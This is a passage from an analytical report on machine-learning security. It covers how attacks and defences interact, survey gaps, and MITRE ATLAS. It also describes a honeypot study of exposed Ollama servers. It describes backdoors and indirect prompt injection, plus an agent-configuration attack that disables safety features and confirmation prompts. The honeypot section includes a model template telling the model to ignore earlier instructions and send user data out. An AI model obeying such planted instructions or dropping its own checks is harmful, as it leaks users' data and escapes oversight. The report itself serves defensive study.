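The guideline's predictions match most of the survey, but this is weak support because the survey and the list of factors draw on the same literature. Predictions about unstudied pairs are a better test, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan tested two. Both tests used Census, a table of personal details from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

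The first prediction was that training a model to treat groups equally would make data reconstruction harder. The experiment compared an ordinary model with a fair one, each with ten input attributes, and had an attacker try to recover the inputs from the outputs. The attacker's average error rose from 0.85 with the ordinary model to 0.95 with the fair one, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 for both models, and with 30 it was 0.95 and 0.94. The benefit was expected to shrink in this way, since more attributes make reconstruction hard anyway. Fairness training would therefore give a system with many attributes no useful protection against reconstruction.

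The second was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell whether 50% or some other share of the people in the data were women. For most shares, the attacker did better than guessing, which would be right half the time. When the alternative was 10%, accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 81.1% for models with 15 attributes, depending on the type of explanation, but only from 50.4% to 59.9% for models with 35. Larger models leaked more. Accuracy was close to guessing for models with about 5,800 parameters and between 69.9% and 74.1% for those with about 733,000.

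This test shows that explanations contain information about the training data. However, it compares the attack with guessing rather than with an attack on the model's ordinary answers, so it does not show that publishing explanations gives an attacker anything extra. An attacker who can already learn the share of women from the ordinary answers may not need the explanations.

### Defences that break other defences

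Defences against different attacks can conflict when a developer combines them. Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined methods of proving ownership with differentially private training and with defences against evasion. Several pairs failed, and relaxing the settings produced no good compromise between the two defences in a pair. Redesigning the ownership check so that it no longer relied on what private training suppresses solved that conflict, but the same approach did not help with evasion defences.

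Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a rule called Def\Con for predicting such conflicts without running an experiment. An older rule held that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, namely before, during or after training. Def\Con adds two reasons why a later defence may defeat an earlier one: it may overwrite the earlier defence's changes, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier defence uses. The rule works as follows:

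1. If both defences act at the same stage, look at what the second one changes. If it alters the whole model or the whole dataset, they conflict. If it alters only some records or answers, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, ask whether the first relies on a weakness such as a backdoor. If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, ask whether the second protects against that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect. If so, they conflict, and otherwise they are compatible.

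A developer might add a backdoor watermark to the training data and then use adversarial training. The older rule would allow this combination because the two defences act at different stages. Under Def\Con, they conflict because the watermark relies on a backdoor, and adversarial training weakens backdoors as a side effect. Szyller and Asokan had found this conflict in their experiments.

The developer could instead place the watermark in the finished model's answers by changing a few of them, so that a copy trained on those answers inherits the watermark. Def\Con allows this combination, and it worked on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The watermark carried over to the copy every time, and the model got 80.4% of adversarial examples right, compared with 76.6% for adversarial training alone.

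Duddu, Zhang and Asokan first applied Def\Con to eight combinations with known results. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. Def\Con recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, so its balanced accuracy was (80% + 100%) / 2 = 90%. The older rule also recognised four compatible pairs but missed every conflict, which gives 40%. Def\Con was wrong only about a watermark combined with differential privacy. It predicted a conflict because private training suppresses unusual records, but the watermark in the original experiment looked enough like normal data to survive.

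These eight results favour the rule, because Duddu, Zhang and Asokan used the same literature to develop it. They then tested 30 new pairs of defences on Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, where Def\Con scored 86% and the older rule 36%. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), an overview of this research, gives the raw count as 27 correct out of 30. The new pairs are better evidence than the first eight, but they were all tested on image classifiers. They also exclude ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining those defences would require modifying them or training in an unusual way.

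The rule checks only whether each defence still works, so a combination it allows may make the model too inaccurate to use. Its third step also depends on a good list of side effects. If nobody has noticed that a defence weakens backdoors, Def\Con will allow a combination that fails.

### Testing for interactions, and the evidence from language models

Measuring side effects takes a lot of work because each attack and defence comes with its own code, data and assumptions. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library that lets a developer apply a defence and then run attacks that the defence was not designed to stop. The paper compares 11 existing libraries and finds none suitable for this. The library covers the eight risks in the survey, but it includes only one attack for most of them and no defence against attribute inference or distribution inference.

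Using one attack per risk makes defences easy to compare but could make some look safer than they are. If membership inference fails after a developer applies a defence, the model may leak less, or the defence may only have disrupted that particular attack. A developer who gets a reassuring result from Amulet should therefore also try an attack tailored to the defence.

Most of the experiments above use classifiers of images or tables, but the explanation based on memorisation may extend to language models, which sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that this happens more with larger models and with text that appears many times in the training data, so both factors should matter for chatbots too. Other factors, such as a record's distance from a decision boundary, have no obvious equivalent when a model writes text.

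As a first step towards testing language models, Waheed and colleagues extended Amulet to Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to classify short texts and inserted a backdoor triggered by a word or phrase. They then examined a defence designed for text backdoors, which deletes words that look out of place, and the side effect of differentially private training on the same backdoor. Adding text to the library required three new components and no changes to the existing ones. Because the model is still used as a classifier, such a test provides little evidence about chatbots that write free text or use tools.

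### The relations as a graph

Attacks and defences can be drawn as nodes in a graph, with labelled arrows for the relations between them. Each row of this table is one arrow.

| From | Relation | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Enables | Evasion | Papernot and colleagues in 2017, and later work |
| Model extraction | Enables | Distribution inference | One study, two face datasets, large effect |
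| Data reconstruction | Enables | Distribution and attribute inference | One study, two face datasets |
| Data reconstruction | Enables | Membership inference | One study, two image datasets, small effect |
| Poisoning | Amplifies | Membership inference | Tramèr and colleagues in 2022, and four other papers |
| Poisoning | Weakens | Model extraction | One study, two image datasets, open to another reading |
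| Evasion | Shares a mechanism with | Poisoning | Fowl and colleagues in 2021; Wen and colleagues limit how far defences carry over |
| Adversarial training | Side effect: strengthens | Membership inference | Experiments by Song and colleagues, and a proof about training-set size |
| Outlier removal | Side effect: strengthens | Membership inference | Mainly Carlini and colleagues |
| Differential privacy | Side effect: strengthens | Evasion | Studies disagree, and settings matter |
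| Group fairness | Side effect: weakens | Data reconstruction | One study, one dataset, only with few attributes |
| Explanations | Side effect: may strengthen | Distribution inference | One study, one dataset, compared only with guessing |
| Adversarial training | Side effect: weakens | Backdoor watermarks | Szyller and Asokan |

The arrow between poisoning and extraction needed a label outside the four because one attack can also hinder another. Of the relations here, only the shared mechanism has no direction.

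Duddu is an author of the survey, Def\Con, Amulet and the study of colluding attackers. The older links come from several independent groups, but most rows marked "one study" come from this line of research, and others need to repeat those results before they can be treated as settled.

A graph also shows paths that a list of pairs would hide. For example, a developer might use adversarial training to prevent evasion. This training makes membership inference easier, and an attacker can use membership inference to identify training records. The attacker can then use those records to build a better copy of the model, which makes evasion easier, so the defence would have helped the attack it was meant to stop. None of the experiments described here measures this whole path, and the effect may be too weak to matter because part of it could be lost at every step.

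The first arrow in the table applies to the copied detector. The last row is the most useful for the backdoored download, because if adversarial training can damage an owner's watermark, it might also damage a stranger's backdoor, although the company could not rely on that. No arrow applies to the poisoned document. The survey's eight risks do not include prompt injection, and an attack that works by giving a model instructions depends little on how much the model has memorised.

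## Whether domain-specific surveys hide these relations

The experiments behind the graph appeared in separate papers over many years, so someone who learns the field from surveys may never see the results together. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, complain that existing studies largely treat threats "in isolation". One possible cause is that many surveys cover a single domain, such as images or malware. The argument has three premises:

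1. People can see a relation between two attacks only where someone has described both in common terms.
2. A domain-specific survey selects papers by the kind of data and defines attacks by what an attacker can change in that domain.
3. Many relations join attacks that fall in different surveys.

If all three are true, someone who reads domain-specific surveys one by one will miss many of the relations. The first two are partly true. The third is mostly false for surveys divided by domain, because two attacks with a known relation usually belong to the same domain.

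### How much depends on common terms

A tester can find an enabling relation with very little shared vocabulary. In the copied-detector case, the tester can check whether files prepared with the copy get past the original detector more often than files prepared without it. If they do, copying the detector helped, regardless of what the two attacks are called.

Shared mechanisms are harder to see. An altered photograph and a corrupted training set look like different problems until someone describes both as a choice of data that maximises the attacker's gain, as Biggio and Roli did. Common terms also help people predict relations that nobody has tested. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan could predict that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data because they had described the defence and the attack using the same list of factors. Domain-specific surveys therefore hide shared mechanisms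 and relations that could be predicted, but not relations that someone finds by experiment.

### The rediscovery of evasion

Evasion is the best-known case of researchers overlooking work in another domain. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier, which adds up a score for each feature, while leaving the message readable. Ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues published their finding that tiny changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks. According to Biggio and Roli, the research that followed rediscovered phenomena that others had explored. Researchers in the older field had held a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2007 and a seminar on machine learning and security in 2013.

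Biggio and Roli object that many later papers treat 2014 as the start of the field. Both had published on evasion before 2014, so they have a stake in the earlier date, but anyone can check it against the 2004 papers. Tekeste and colleagues make the same complaint in 2026 and name four surveys that appear to accept the later date. Their complaint adds little independent support, because their introduction closely follows Biggio and Roli's, and one of the four surveys is Biggio and Roli's own, which says the start date "is not 2014".

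The boundary between domains may have helped to hide the earlier work, since spam is text and the famous later results concerned images. But the newer researchers seem to have lost touch with work on older kinds of model at least as much as with work on other kinds of data. Biggio and Roli cite eleven papers that implicitly accept the wrong date, all focused on deep networks. They place eight in computer security and only three in computer vision. Spam filtering is a computer-security problem, so the eight overlooked work in their own field. Of the three remaining surveys that Tekeste and colleagues name, only Akhtar and Mian's covers a single domain.

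The link between copying and evasion, one of the relations in the graph, has a similar history. A standard reference for it is the 2017 study of substitute models by Papernot and colleagues, but Biggio and Roli point out that earlier work showed attacks transferring between learning algorithms before anyone showed this for deep networks.

The evidence for the second premise, which also concerns how surveys define attacks, is mixed. Domain-specific surveys do add their own conditions. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, describes changes to network traffic that fool the detector while preserving the purpose of the attack. But these surveys often add such conditions to general terms instead of replacing the terms. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), which covers malware detectors that turn programs into images, separates changes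 to the program from changes to its features, as malware researchers do, but also uses a taxonomy designed for deep-learning classifiers in general. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, the malware study that keeps the old general axes, also treats evasion and poisoning together.

### Both ends of a relation in one domain

Enabling, amplifying and side effects usually occur within one domain, because each involves a single model, or a model and its copy, and a model usually handles one kind of data. For example, an attacker may copy a malware detector in order to evade it, poisoning may make a face recogniser leak its training data, and adversarial training may make it easier to tell who was in that data. A malware survey that covers every type of attack would therefore include both the copying and the evasion.

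Separate surveys of model extraction and evasion would split up related attacks. Many of the known relations were first shown within image classification, where no domain boundary separated the attacks. This suggests that dividing the literature by type of attack hides more relations than dividing it by domain.

Wang and Luan's own evidence suggests the same. They sort threats into four classes: data to data, data to model, model to data, and model to model. They then compare their survey with six earlier ones, on data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks and model extraction. Each of the six covers only one class, and Wang and Luan find that none shows how threats feed into one another. But each survey covers a single type of attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether domain-specific surveys do any better.

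Surveys of one type of attack also seem to be common. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the attack and defence papers that earlier surveys cite. The paper's text mentions 21 surveys besides the main sample, but its list has 24. Of these 24, eleven cover membership inference, adversarial examples or model stealing, five cover a domain (language models or speech), and eight cover other topics such as deepfakes. Zhang did not choose the surveys at random, so these proportions are only weak evidence.

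Domain-specific surveys may also hide relations between attacks because they cite few papers on defences. In Zhang's main sample of 16 papers that systematise knowledge, the five that cite the most attack papers per defence paper each concern a single class of attack. The survey with the highest ratio, on black-box adversarial attacks, cites 34.4 attack papers for every defence paper. A reader of such a survey will learn little about defences, and probably less about their side effects on other attacks.

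A direct test of the third premise would count how many surveys from several domains mention each of three relations: that copying a model enables evasion, that poisoning can increase leaks, and that defences have side effects. Without such a count, we can't say how often domain-specific surveys omit these relations. Some surveys do discuss relations of some kind. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that attackers can adapt after probing a detector, which is close to the first relation. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of computer vision, presents adversarial attacks as both threats and tools for defence.

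The third premise does hold for systems that combine several kinds of data. Tekeste and colleagues describe a backdoor that Hammoud and colleagues built into a model that recognises actions in video. The model makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when one trigger appears in the picture and another in the sound. Most detection methods examine one kind of data at a time, so they can miss the attack. A survey of attacks on image models and another of attacks on audio models might each describe half of it. Such cases may become more common as more models take several kinds of input.

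### Relations that may hold in only one domain

Merging the surveys could create a different problem, because readers may assume that a general claim such as "adversarial training protects against evasion" is equally true for photographs and electricity meters. Tekeste and colleagues report a study by Bondok and colleagues of smart grids, where a shared model forecasts power use from data held by many customers. Adversarial training did not always protect the model against new evasion attacks. The attackers exploited differences in customers' consumption patterns to make changes that looked statistically normal but caused large forecasting errors. Tekeste and colleagues conclude that training methods developed for still images are not automatically secure for data that changes over time.

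Attacks can be equally hard to transfer between types of data. In their survey of voice systems, Kamel and colleagues list a backdoor attack that succeeded 98.66% of the time against speaker recognition but transferred poorly to text and tabular data. Someone who read only the success rate in a general table would overestimate the threat to a system that processes text.

Sometimes a relation between attacks seems to carry over to another domain but may work differently there. Fowl and colleagues used adversarial pictures to poison training data, and Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report something similar for malware. They altered malicious programs to evade a detector, then added some of them to the training data with false labels. When these programs made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of adversarial malware that got past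 the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

That looks like the same relation in a second domain, with a large effect from very little poison. But Fowl and colleagues kept the original labels, whereas Košťál and Jureček changed them, and training a detector on malware labeled as harmless could be enough to cause the errors. A graph that covers several domains should therefore record the domain and conditions in which each arrow was tested. A general scheme can then show that a relation is limited to one domain, which a survey of that domain alone cannot.

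### Whether finding relations is a job for surveys

Researchers found most of the relations in the graph by running one attack after another, or by attacking a model that already had a defence. Song and colleagues, for example, had to run experiments to learn how much adversarial training increases membership inference, because they could not have worked it out by reorganising the literature. On this view, surveys usually omit a relation because nobody has tested it yet, and better experiments would help more than better taxonomies.

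Surveys can help researchers decide which relations to test, although confirming a relation still requires testing it. The reviewers of the survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan observed that earlier papers had noted side effects of defences only informally. They credited the survey's framework with revealing unmeasured interactions and suggesting conjectures to test. This helps because there are too many pairs of defences and risks to test at random. Waheed and colleagues note that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions.

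Even researchers who study relations can miss one another's results. Duddu, He and colleagues treated the effect of poisoning on model extraction as untested when they ran their experiment. But Wang and Luan cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found backdoors can make a later extraction less effective, so a second study supports the graph's link from poisoning to extraction. A shared list of relations would have helped, although neither group was confined to a domain-specific survey.

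### Who points out the gaps

People who propose a new taxonomy have a reason to stress what older ones lack, and this affects what they compare. Wang and Luan's table omits the survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, which had already brought many interactions together. Wang and Luan also give little space to classic evasion in their survey because, they say, others have covered it well. They mention that a copied model can help an attacker make adversarial examples, but readers will need another survey to follow the copied-detector case to its end.

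Kiribuchi and colleagues divide surveys by type of model rather than by domain. They complain that surveys cover either predictive models, such as classifiers, or generative ones, such as chatbots, and they offer a guide to both. They also describe a survey by Kong and colleagues that sorts attacks by domain but covers images, text and malware together. Tekeste and colleagues present their own survey as broader than earlier work, but admit that the heavily studied areas of images and text have largely shaped its taxonomy.

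A gap can be real even if whoever reports it has an interest in finding one, but that interest is a reason to check each gap against the older work, as the misreading of Biggio and Roli shows.

### An audit within one domain

A recent audit of attacks on language models suggests that the literature is not well connected even within a single domain, so boundaries between domains are probably not the main problem. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) started with 932 papers from a public database, dated from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. They used a language model to extract every mention of an attack on a model in use, which gave 6,366 mentions from 863 papers. They then merged different names for the same attack, using more than 50 groups of variants compiled by hand, which left 2,521 distinct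 attacks.

One attack had 29 names across 376 papers, and another had 11 names across 259. A reader who sees two of these names may not realise that they refer to the same attack, and so may not connect the two papers' findings. This supports the first premise, but all of these papers concern language models, so boundaries between domains cannot have caused the inconsistent naming.

Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks into a taxonomy with 507 entries. They found attacks for 401 of these and added the other 106 themselves, to leave room for attacks that the papers did not mention. They also placed every entry in a grid of four targets and six kinds of technique, which has 24 cells. Finally, they checked which cells six public benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, cover:

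| Measure | Covered by the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cells of the grid | At most 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Cells, without those covered only partly | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Entries in the taxonomy | About 80% |

The first and last figures differ so much because most entries fall in a few heavily studied cells. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since counting entries gives little weight to neglected threats. That is reasonable, but the 25% depends on how they drew the grid, and merging some columns would raise it. They also found that no benchmark covers any of the 27 entries on disrupting a service or the 33 on a model's internal workings. This finding is more robust because redrawing the grid would not change it.

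They also tested agreement directly. Two people classified the same 115 attacks and chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. For the much finer choice among taxonomy entries, Iyer and colleagues report κ = 0.70, where

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of attacks on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.70 is respectable with so many entries, but two careful people would still classify many attacks differently.

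The audit has some weak points. The corpus contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey, although Iyer and colleagues say that their taxonomy includes the techniques in the other 18. They also write that their three main benchmarks share no cells, but their own table puts two of them in the same two cells. This error does not affect the 25% figure, but it makes the benchmarks look more disconnected than they are.

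One of those shared cells covers stealing information through indirect prompt injection, which is where the poisoned document fits most naturally. The taxonomy lists nothing in that cell, even though two benchmarks test this kind of attack. Someone could instead file the case under hijacking a system or its tools, because the assistant has to send a message. The grid doesn't clearly classify an attack that takes over a tool to steal data.

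The audit measures how much of a 24-cell grid a benchmark covers. The grid assigns each attack one target and one technique and doesn't link it to any other attack, so a benchmark could cover all 24 cells and still test every attack alone. The audit also excludes 414 types of attack on training found in the same papers, so it could not show that poisoning increases leaks.

### The claim that survives

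Domain-specific surveys can hide the fact that people working with another kind of data have already found the same attack, mechanism or side effect. They do much less to hide relations between attacks on a single model, which surveys of one type of attack are more likely to hide. Inconsistent names can hide relations in either kind of survey.

The team that runs the malware detector could learn from a thorough malware survey how copying the detector helps an attacker evade it. The survey might not cover a conflict between two defences they plan to combine, because the main tests of Def\Con used image classifiers. They would have to look for that evidence outside malware research and then check whether it holds for malware.

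## Threat matrices and the order of an attacker's steps

Even a malware survey that connects copying a detector with evading it may leave out what the attacker does before and after. People who investigate break-ins need to know the order of events, and for ordinary computer networks many of them record it using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by the US non-profit MITRE.

ATT&CK is a threat matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's immediate purpose, and lists techniques for achieving it. An incident is a sequence of these techniques. Suppose a thief emails a clerk an invoice containing a hidden script. The clerk opens it, the script runs and finds a saved password, and the thief uses the password to copy the customer database to an outside server. Those steps fall under Initial Access, Execution, Credential Access and Exfiltration. An investigator who finds evidence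 of one step can look for the others, and a defender can ask which step would have been easiest to block.

### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and several other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which applied this format to attacks on machine learning. Earlier that year, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft had reported that most of the 28 organisations they interviewed lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Many security analysts already knew ATT&CK, so they could start with a familiar format.

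The matrix became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which MITRE (2021) launched with its own website in June 2021. The table compares four releases. The figures for the second come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for the fourth come from CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry on a training site. The third row is less certain because its source is an unofficial web page, also called *MITRE ATLAS*.

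| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| 5.0.0, 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.4.0, early 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | Not given | Not given | 57 |

Between version 5.0.0 and May 2026, the number of techniques grew by about half and the number of case studies by almost three quarters. MITRE (2026) credits a project called Secure AI with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The number of tactics has hardly changed. It returned to sixteen in October 2025, when MITRE added Lateral Movement, which means moving from one compromised system to another.

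Some of the growth comes from dividing old entries more finely, and as with FRAME, more entries do not mean more danger. In March 2026, for instance, MITRE split Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bills, according to whether the attacker sends many queries that each need little computation, sends a few that need a lot, or makes an AI agent do unnecessary work.

### What an entry records

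In the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two, *AI Model Access* and *AI Attack Staging*, are specific to AI. *AI Model Access* covers ways of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to putting an object in front of its camera. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model, poisoning the target model or crafting adversarial inputs. An attacker can do some of this offline, where the defender has little chance to stop it.

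Each technique also has one of three maturity levels. *Feasible* means researchers have made it work, *demonstrated* means testers have used it on a realistic system, and *realized* means a real attacker has used it. Platform labels show whether the technique applies to predictive AI, such as classifiers, to generative AI, or to agentic AI, meaning models that can use tools. A fourth label, "Enterprise", marks techniques against ordinary systems and people, such as phishing. The table gives the entries for some of the attacks described earlier.

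| Attack | ATLAS entry | Maturity | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evade AI Model | Realized | Predictive |
| Poisoning of training data | Training Data Poisoning | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| Using a backdoor | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Demonstrated | Predictive |
| Model extraction | Extract AI Model | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| Membership inference | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible | Predictive, generative, agentic |
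| Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated | Generative, agentic |

These levels depend on what people have noticed as well as on what attackers do. Malware that gets past a detector leaves a malicious file that an investigator may find, but membership inference may consist of a few ordinary-looking queries, and the victim may never learn of it. For a company with sensitive training data, the level "feasible" is therefore not evidence that nobody is using membership inference.

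Some labels are also hard to defend. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as only feasible, although the same entry cites several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE also limits Insert Backdoor Trigger to predictive AI, but its entry for training-data poisoning includes backdoors and covers all three kinds of AI. An analyst who filters the matrix for generative AI would find the step that plants a backdoor in a chatbot but not the step that activates it.

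### The agent techniques and OpenClaw

MITRE has added most of its techniques for attacking agents since September 2025. It also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise, which dates from 2023, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The newer entries include:

- *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (September 2025): the attacker gets instructions into an agent's memory or a long conversation, so that they affect what it does later.
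- *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* (November 2025): some agents cannot use certain tools while they are handling untrusted text. The attacker's text therefore tells the agent to wait for the user's next request.
- *AI Agent* (January 2026): the attacker uses an agent already on the victim's system as a remote control, for example by having it fetch and carry out commands.
- *Modify Prompt Construction Logic* (July 2026): the attacker leaves a model's weights alone and changes the template that assembles its prompts, which may come in the same file.

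The last technique complicates the advice to classify a backdoored download under stored weights, because the hidden instruction may be in the template, where a search of the weights will not find it.

In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The unofficial page credits it with seven new techniques. Several entries that MITRE created in the last days of January would apply to an agent of this kind. Two of them, joined by an older entry on changing an agent's configuration, describe a possible attack:

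1. A user clicks a malicious link. The agent does not check which website is contacting it, so the attacker's page can connect to it.
2. The attacker changes the agent's settings to turn off its safety features and its requests for confirmation.
3. The attacker has the agent run tools on the computer itself instead of in an isolated environment.

This attack doesn't require the model to misread an input or the attacker to alter the model's training, so Barreno and colleagues' axes would describe little of it. Each step does fit in a column of a threat matrix, because the columns describe the attacker's purposes, whether or not the model makes a mistake.

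### A case study as a path

ATLAS case studies include the attack on Proofpoint's email protection system mentioned in the first section. Its main steps fit the matrix as follows:

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers noticed that the system wrote its model's scores into email headers | Discovery | Discover AI Model Outputs |
| They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
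| They trained a copy of the model on the emails and scores | AI Attack Staging | Train Proxy via Replication |
| They used the copy to learn which features of an email improved its score | AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data |
| They wrote malicious emails that got past the original | Defense Evasion | Evade AI Model |

This is much more informative than labelling the attack "evasion", because it shows that the company could have made the attack harder by removing the scores from the headers, without changing the model. MITRE describes the technique in the first row as finding outputs that a system can function without.

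CyberDefenders explains that the columns, read from left to right, trace an attack from early reconnaissance to final impact. The Proofpoint researchers worked in a different order. Discovery, which means learning about a system from the inside, came first here, although its column is well to the right of AI Model Access. The columns show only a typical order, so an investigator has to number the steps to record the actual one.

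The path also doesn't record which steps the attack depended on. The researchers needed the scores to train their copy this way, but the table would look the same if the scores had only been useful. A defender has to work out from the description which steps were essential.

### The three test cases in the matrix

The table files each case using the definitions in the July 2026 file.

| Test case | Steps and tactics |
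|---|---|
| Backdoored download | Someone poisons the model (AI Attack Staging) and publishes it (Resource Development). The company downloads it (Initial Access) and loads it (Execution). Months later, a visitor shows the camera the trigger (AI Model Access) and gets past the check (Defense Evasion). |
| Poisoned document | The document reaches the assistant (Initial Access), which follows the hidden instructions (Execution), finds private data (Collection) and sends it out (Exfiltration). |
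| Copied detector | The attacker queries the detector (AI Model Access), trains a copy and uses it to prepare a malicious file (AI Attack Staging), then gets the file past the original (Defense Evasion). |

The matrix handles the backdoored download better than any scheme so far. The attacker's axes had no place for the company's decision to download the model, whereas ATLAS has separate entries for compromising a model in the supply chain and for a user loading an unsafe one. The company also doesn't need to know how the supplier made the backdoor to classify the attack, because the entry Poison AI Model covers both training on poisoned data and editing the weights. The last step is harder to classify, because the visitor's entry looks more like Initial Access than Defense Evasion if an investigator counts the building as the system under attack.

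For the poisoned document, the matrix separates taking over the assistant from stealing the data. In the grid that Iyer and colleagues used, those two descriptions competed for the same attack. Here they are successive steps. Choosing the technique for the first step is harder, because it depends on how the document arrived:

- If the attacker tampered with a data source that the assistant reaches through a tool, it is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.
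- If the text came in through something open to the public, such as an email inbox, it may also be Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.
- If the assistant read it on the attacker's own website, it may be Drive-by Compromise.

MITRE states these rules in the entry. They should help two analysts who know how the document arrived to agree on a technique, but the description of the test case leaves out how it arrived. Daigle found the same problem with incident reports, and a more detailed catalogue makes the problem worse because analysts need more facts to apply it.

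With a threat matrix, the attack that uses a copied detector can finally be described as a single sequence of steps, although the entry for crafting adversarial data omits the requirement that the altered file still work as malware.

### What a honeypot recorded

Case studies cover only attacks that somebody chose to write up. A honeypot, a fake system that records what visitors do to it, is less selective. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) uses a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on a user's own computer. Ollama does not ask for a password by default, and Xu and colleagues had earlier counted 152,137 exposed Ollama addresses over 362 days.

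Elzer and colleagues ran four honeypots from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. None used a language model. Two gave fixed replies, while the other two kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could answer common prompts, such as simple sums.

In 84 days, they recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses:

| Kind of request | Number | Share |
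|---|---|---|
| Asking which models or software version the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sending the model a prompt or other input | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Trying to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, probably to check whether a real model was answering. Only 19 tested the model's safeguards by asking for something harmful, such as instructions for making drugs. Most of the traffic therefore came from people or programs exploring the system, and some of it may have come from harmless research scanners.

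Elzer and colleagues then sorted the behaviour that looked like an attack by ATLAS tactic. They write "AI Attack Adaptation" where the July file has "AI Attack Staging", perhaps because they used a different release.

| Tactic | Attacker's purpose | What the honeypots recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Plan the attack | Scans of almost every function the server offers |
| Resource Development | Acquire tools or other resources | Attempts to download models that no longer refuse requests |
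| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on the model | Models with misleading names and altered prompts |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Use of the server without a password |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model | The same use without a password |
| Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | Code for mining cryptocurrency |
| Persistence | Keep access | Malicious code in model files |
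| Privilege Escalation | Gain more permissions | Nothing |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Deleting models and writing prompts in other languages |
| Credential Access | Steal passwords or keys | Requests for cloud credentials |
| Discovery | Learn about the system from inside | Questions about its files and settings |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems | Nothing |
| Collection | Gather data | Attempts to recover earlier conversations |
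| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Mining code that would contact an outside server |
| Exfiltration | Send stolen data out | Requests that could have triggered outside connections |
| Impact | Disrupt or damage the system | Prompts designed to use up computing power |

Elzer and colleagues found examples of 14 of the 16 tactics, but the attacks were less varied than this because some behaviors count under more than one tactic. Using the server without a password accounts for two tactics. Attempts to read files by putting a path where a model's name should go appear under Execution, Discovery and Collection, and the mining code appears under both Execution and Command and Control. Because the honeypots ran none of this code and held no real data, the entries for later steps describe what an attacker tried or could have done. They don't report how many requests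 fall under each tactic, so a reader cannot tell which tactics were common.

The absence of the two tactics is weak evidence about attackers, because the honeypots had no higher permissions to gain and no other systems to reach. The design also excluded attacks on training, and the honeypots recorded no indirect prompt injection. The study therefore can't show how common the backdoored download or the poisoned document is.

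One series of requests, all from a single source in Russia, shows how an attack can move back and forth across the matrix, in this case from Credential Access and Discovery to Persistence and back. The sender first asked the server to fetch "models" from internal addresses, including one where cloud servers keep credentials. The sender then created a model with instructions in its template to ignore earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. After that, the sender created more models, one with instructions to fetch from the same internal address, and finally used file paths as model names to try to reach files elsewhere on the server.

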